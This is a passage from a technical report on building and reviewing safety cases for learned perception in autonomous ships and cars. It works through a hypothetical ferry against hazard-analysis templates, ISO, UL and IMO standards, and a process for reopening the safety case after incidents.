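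Mitigations can have side effects. According to Abrecht and colleagues, training a network to resist deliberately misleading images may make it worse on ordinary images or on some kinds of corrupted image. If the ferry's builders retrained the network this way, they would have to check every branch that relies on it, not just the one that prompted the change.

Bloomfield and colleagues use "defeaters" to record a reviewer's doubts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a logged encounter in which the ferry detected a kayak too late. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false, such as the fact that every trial used the same bright yellow kayak. The builders answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the ferry or a narrower claim, and keep the exchange in the safety case so that a later reviewer can check whether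 the answer still holds.

One template for hazard analysis covers whether the process was appropriate, whether qualified people carried it out, and whether they found all relevant scenarios and possible controls. Another, for a learned sensor, bases confidence on both trials and the way developers built the sensor. The template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On a ferry, these might check the visibility, the state of the camera and whether its reports are plausible.

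Bloomfield and colleagues intend the templates to support the user's own reasoning. They tested parts of the templates in two workshops where experts looked for defeaters. A company that only fills in the names of its sensors will have a tidy document but may never consider the kayak pointing at the ferry.

### ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues report that safety concerns of the kind they list influenced its preparation. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of the trend towards standards that set objectives without prescribing how developers must meet them. Such standards give developers of unusual designs more freedom but leave reviewers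 with more to judge.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, extends IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to artificial intelligence. According to Barker and colleagues, the report places each use of AI in one of three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class 1, but Class 2 needs additional methods, which the report describes. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class 3, and they suggest not using such technology on its own for safety functions. Developers can sometimes move a design from Class 3 to Class 2 by preventing it from learning in service, adding an independent check or providing a safe fallback.

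The report also assigns levels by how the AI is used. Level A1 covers AI that can make decisions automatically within a safety-related system, and Level A2 covers AI that is part of such a system but cannot make decisions automatically.

Barker and colleagues apply the scheme to a hypothetical ship that avoids collisions using cameras and a deep neural network. The network does not learn in service, and radar provides a second source of data, so they put it in Class 2. They set the level at A1 because the ship makes its own decisions. They then work through one desirable property, "specifiability", for a network that must recognise many kinds of object and cope with varied weather and sea states.

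| What the developer has to specify | Details to set | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | How well the data cover the task | Test plans, tracing data to requirements |
| Type of data | Object classes, weather, locations and backgrounds | The same methods |
| Labels | Labelling quality | Written guidelines, independent review of random samples |
| Annotators | Independent people and consistency checks | A minimum number of annotators |

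Barker and colleagues call these details acceptance criteria but give no thresholds. The ferry's builders could not use the table to decide whether 300 images of kayaks are enough, or how often annotators may disagree, so they would have to choose and defend their own thresholds. The example is still useful to a reviewer as a checklist of the numbers that should exist.

Barker and colleagues recommend introducing autonomy gradually, starting in a limited area under close human supervision. This is sensible, but if an operator turns the ferry before its software would have, the log records a safe crossing and does not show whether the software would have turned in time. The builders should therefore record what the software planned to do at each moment and replay the operator's interventions in a simulator.

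### What an assessment of Apollo found

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assesses the perception system of Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, for use on a 3.4 km stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. The researchers described the road, identified hazards and rated their risks. They then used fault trees to turn safety goals for the vehicle into goals for its components, and wrote separate requirements for traditional software and for machine learning. They checked Apollo's design against each requirement and recorded a verdict and the reasons for it.

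The design met 38 of the 58 safety requirements identified, but failed to meet most of the ones specific to machine learning. This suggests that conventional software engineering can leave a large gap in a safety case for learned perception.

The count of 38 does not measure how safe Apollo is, because a design can include a check that does not work in practice, and one missing requirement may matter more than ten others. The assessment concerned the design, so it also did not show how often Apollo would overlook a car on the A270. It is useful to other developers partly because the published workbooks let them dispute a verdict or reuse a requirement.

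### What the IMO code requires

The code for autonomous ships came into effect on July 1, 2026, and remains voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), member states will first gain experience with it, and work on a binding version is due in 2028. IMO expects to adopt that version by July 1, 2030, and to bring it into force on January 1, 2032.

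Chapter 6 describes a five-step approval process: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The company applies to the ship's flag state, and the ship's safety is compared with that expected of a conventional ship. Before testing, the company submits a verification plan. IMO wants this plan to consider incorrect or unexpected inputs, their order and timing, and how the ship reacts to faults. A late AIS report or camera frames in the wrong order would be examples of such inputs. Simulation can contribute but should not replace full-scale tests.

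Under chapter 7, people with relevant expertise should assess the risks. Designers should eliminate hazards where possible and mitigate the rest, mainly with independent layers of protection, with more layers for greater risks. They should also verify that these measures work. The ferry's slow-down rule would pass this check for glare but fail it for the kayak pointing at the ferry.

Chapter 9 calls for systems robust enough to work effectively in adverse conditions, and for redundant subsystems that keep functions going when components fail. It sets no measure of robustness, so a builder could meet the wording with a camera that works in light rain, unless the authority requires it to work in specified conditions of rain, spray and glare.

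Under chapter 8 of the code, the design documents for each autonomous function should list its reasonably foreseeable malfunctions and the resulting degraded states. A worksheet like the ferry's would supply much of this information for perception.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated road vehicles to show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, and authorities audit how they manage safety. This is close to a legal requirement for a safety case.

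### The argument that the list is sufficient

Hawkins and colleagues want a separate argument for why the developers trust their list of hazards. The builders cannot prove that the ferry's list is complete, for reasons given earlier. They can try to show that it is good enough for this ferry and this route, with an argument that rests on five premises:

1. The description of the harbour covers the conditions in which the ferry will operate.
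2. The worksheet includes every piece of information that the decision software takes from the world model.
3. The guidewords cover every way in which one piece of information can be wrong.
4. For each malfunction on the list, there is a tested safeguard, or a named person has accepted the remaining risk.
5. Malfunctions missing from the list add only a tolerable amount of risk.

The premise about the harbour can never be fully true. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD description is always coarse, because nobody can specify every combination of light, texture and weather that affects an image. The builders can reduce the problem by recording real crossings at different hours and in every season, so the data include details nobody thought to specify. They can also narrow the operating conditions, for example by cancelling crossings at dusk.

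The premise about the decision software is the easiest to check. Engineers can search the code for every value it reads from the world model and compare the result with the worksheet. They might find, for example, that the software uses a vessel's length to choose a passing distance, but the worksheet has no row for a wrong length. The check is much weaker if the decision software is itself a neural network, because engineers can see its inputs but may not know how it uses them.

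The guidewords broadly cover single errors, but the builders have to examine combinations separately, such as a kayak that is both detected late and mislabelled.

The premise about safeguards is false if a safeguard works for only some causes of a malfunction, as the ferry's slow-down rule does. A reviewer should look for every row that lists more causes than were tested.

The premise about missing malfunctions is the hardest to support, because the builders have to make a claim about malfunctions they have not found. A statistical formula, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough chance that the next malfunction will be of a new kind. If trials produce 400 malfunctions of 25 kinds, and six of those kinds occur only once, the chance is about 6/400, or 1.5%. If another season of trials lowers this to 0.2%, further trials in this harbour will probably reveal few new kinds.

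The estimate is valid only if conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely the analysts divide malfunctions into kinds. It does not show how dangerous the next new kind will be, and it leaves out any malfunction that nobody noticed during the trials. It can support continuing cautious operation, but using it alone to justify removing a speed limit would be reckless.

Even if all five premises were true, the list would cover only harm that begins with a wrong world model. In May 2026 Waymo recalled vehicles over their response to flooded roads. The software recognised the hazard and slowed down, but then drove on. A perception worksheet would have had no row for this failure, because the flood was already in the world model. More training images of flooded roads would not have fixed it, because the software lacked a decision rule for when a car that has detected water must stop or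 turn back.

The safety case therefore needs a separate branch that assumes perfect perception and examines what the vehicle does. For the ferry, that branch would include the case where perception correctly detects, labels and tracks a kayak but the decision software still takes the ferry too close to it. The two branches must also agree on what perception has to report. If perception reports only "water on the road" and the decision software needs a depth to choose whether to stop, each team can meet its own requirements while the car drives into the flood. Perception would be at fault only if the design had required it to measure the depth and it had failed to.

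### How incidents reopen the case

SACE covers work before a system enters service, so the ferry's operator needs another process for afterwards. The operator should first decide which observations would contradict the safety case. The ferry's requirement allows late reports in 1% of encounters, or about five a year. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the ferry would record ten or more late reports in about 3% of years. The operator could therefore agree in advance to reopen the case at the tenth late report in any year, and after any collision or serious near miss.

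This works only if the operator can recognise late detections. When the ferry first detects a kayak at 60 m, engineers can replay the recording and determine when it came into view. If the ferry never detects the kayak, its log shows an uneventful crossing. The operator should therefore also ask kayak clubs and other crews to report close encounters. The IMO code specifies a minimum of 30 days for data storage, so the recording might already be deleted if a complaint arrives after six weeks. Keeping recordings for a whole season would be safer.

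Suppose an electric surfboard crosses the ferry's path at 8 m/s and the ferry detects it only 60 m away. The incident contradicts the assumption that the trial craft were typical of those in the harbour. The engineers identify the evidence that relied on that assumption, then the claims that relied on that evidence. The late-detection claim no longer has enough support, and neither does any claim about predicting the speed of small craft. Claims about the radar's power supply are unaffected. While the engineers work on a remedy, the operator can reduce the ferry's speed or suspend crossings when surfboards are likely.

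Retraining the network on images of surfboards creates a new version, which the 600 trial encounters did not test. The new version may detect surfboards but miss more kayaks. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for changes separates the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that the developers implemented and deployed it correctly. For the ferry, the first claim requires new trials with both kinds of craft, and the second requires a check that the vessel is running the tested version.

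Under the IMO code, if a change to the original assumptions or equipment alters how the ship operates, the affected part of the risk assessment has to be repeated. IMO gives the example of a control centre that was approved for one ship and then takes on a second. The ferry and its software might be unchanged, but the operator would have less time to notice a kayak, so every claim that relies on the operator would need to be reassessed.
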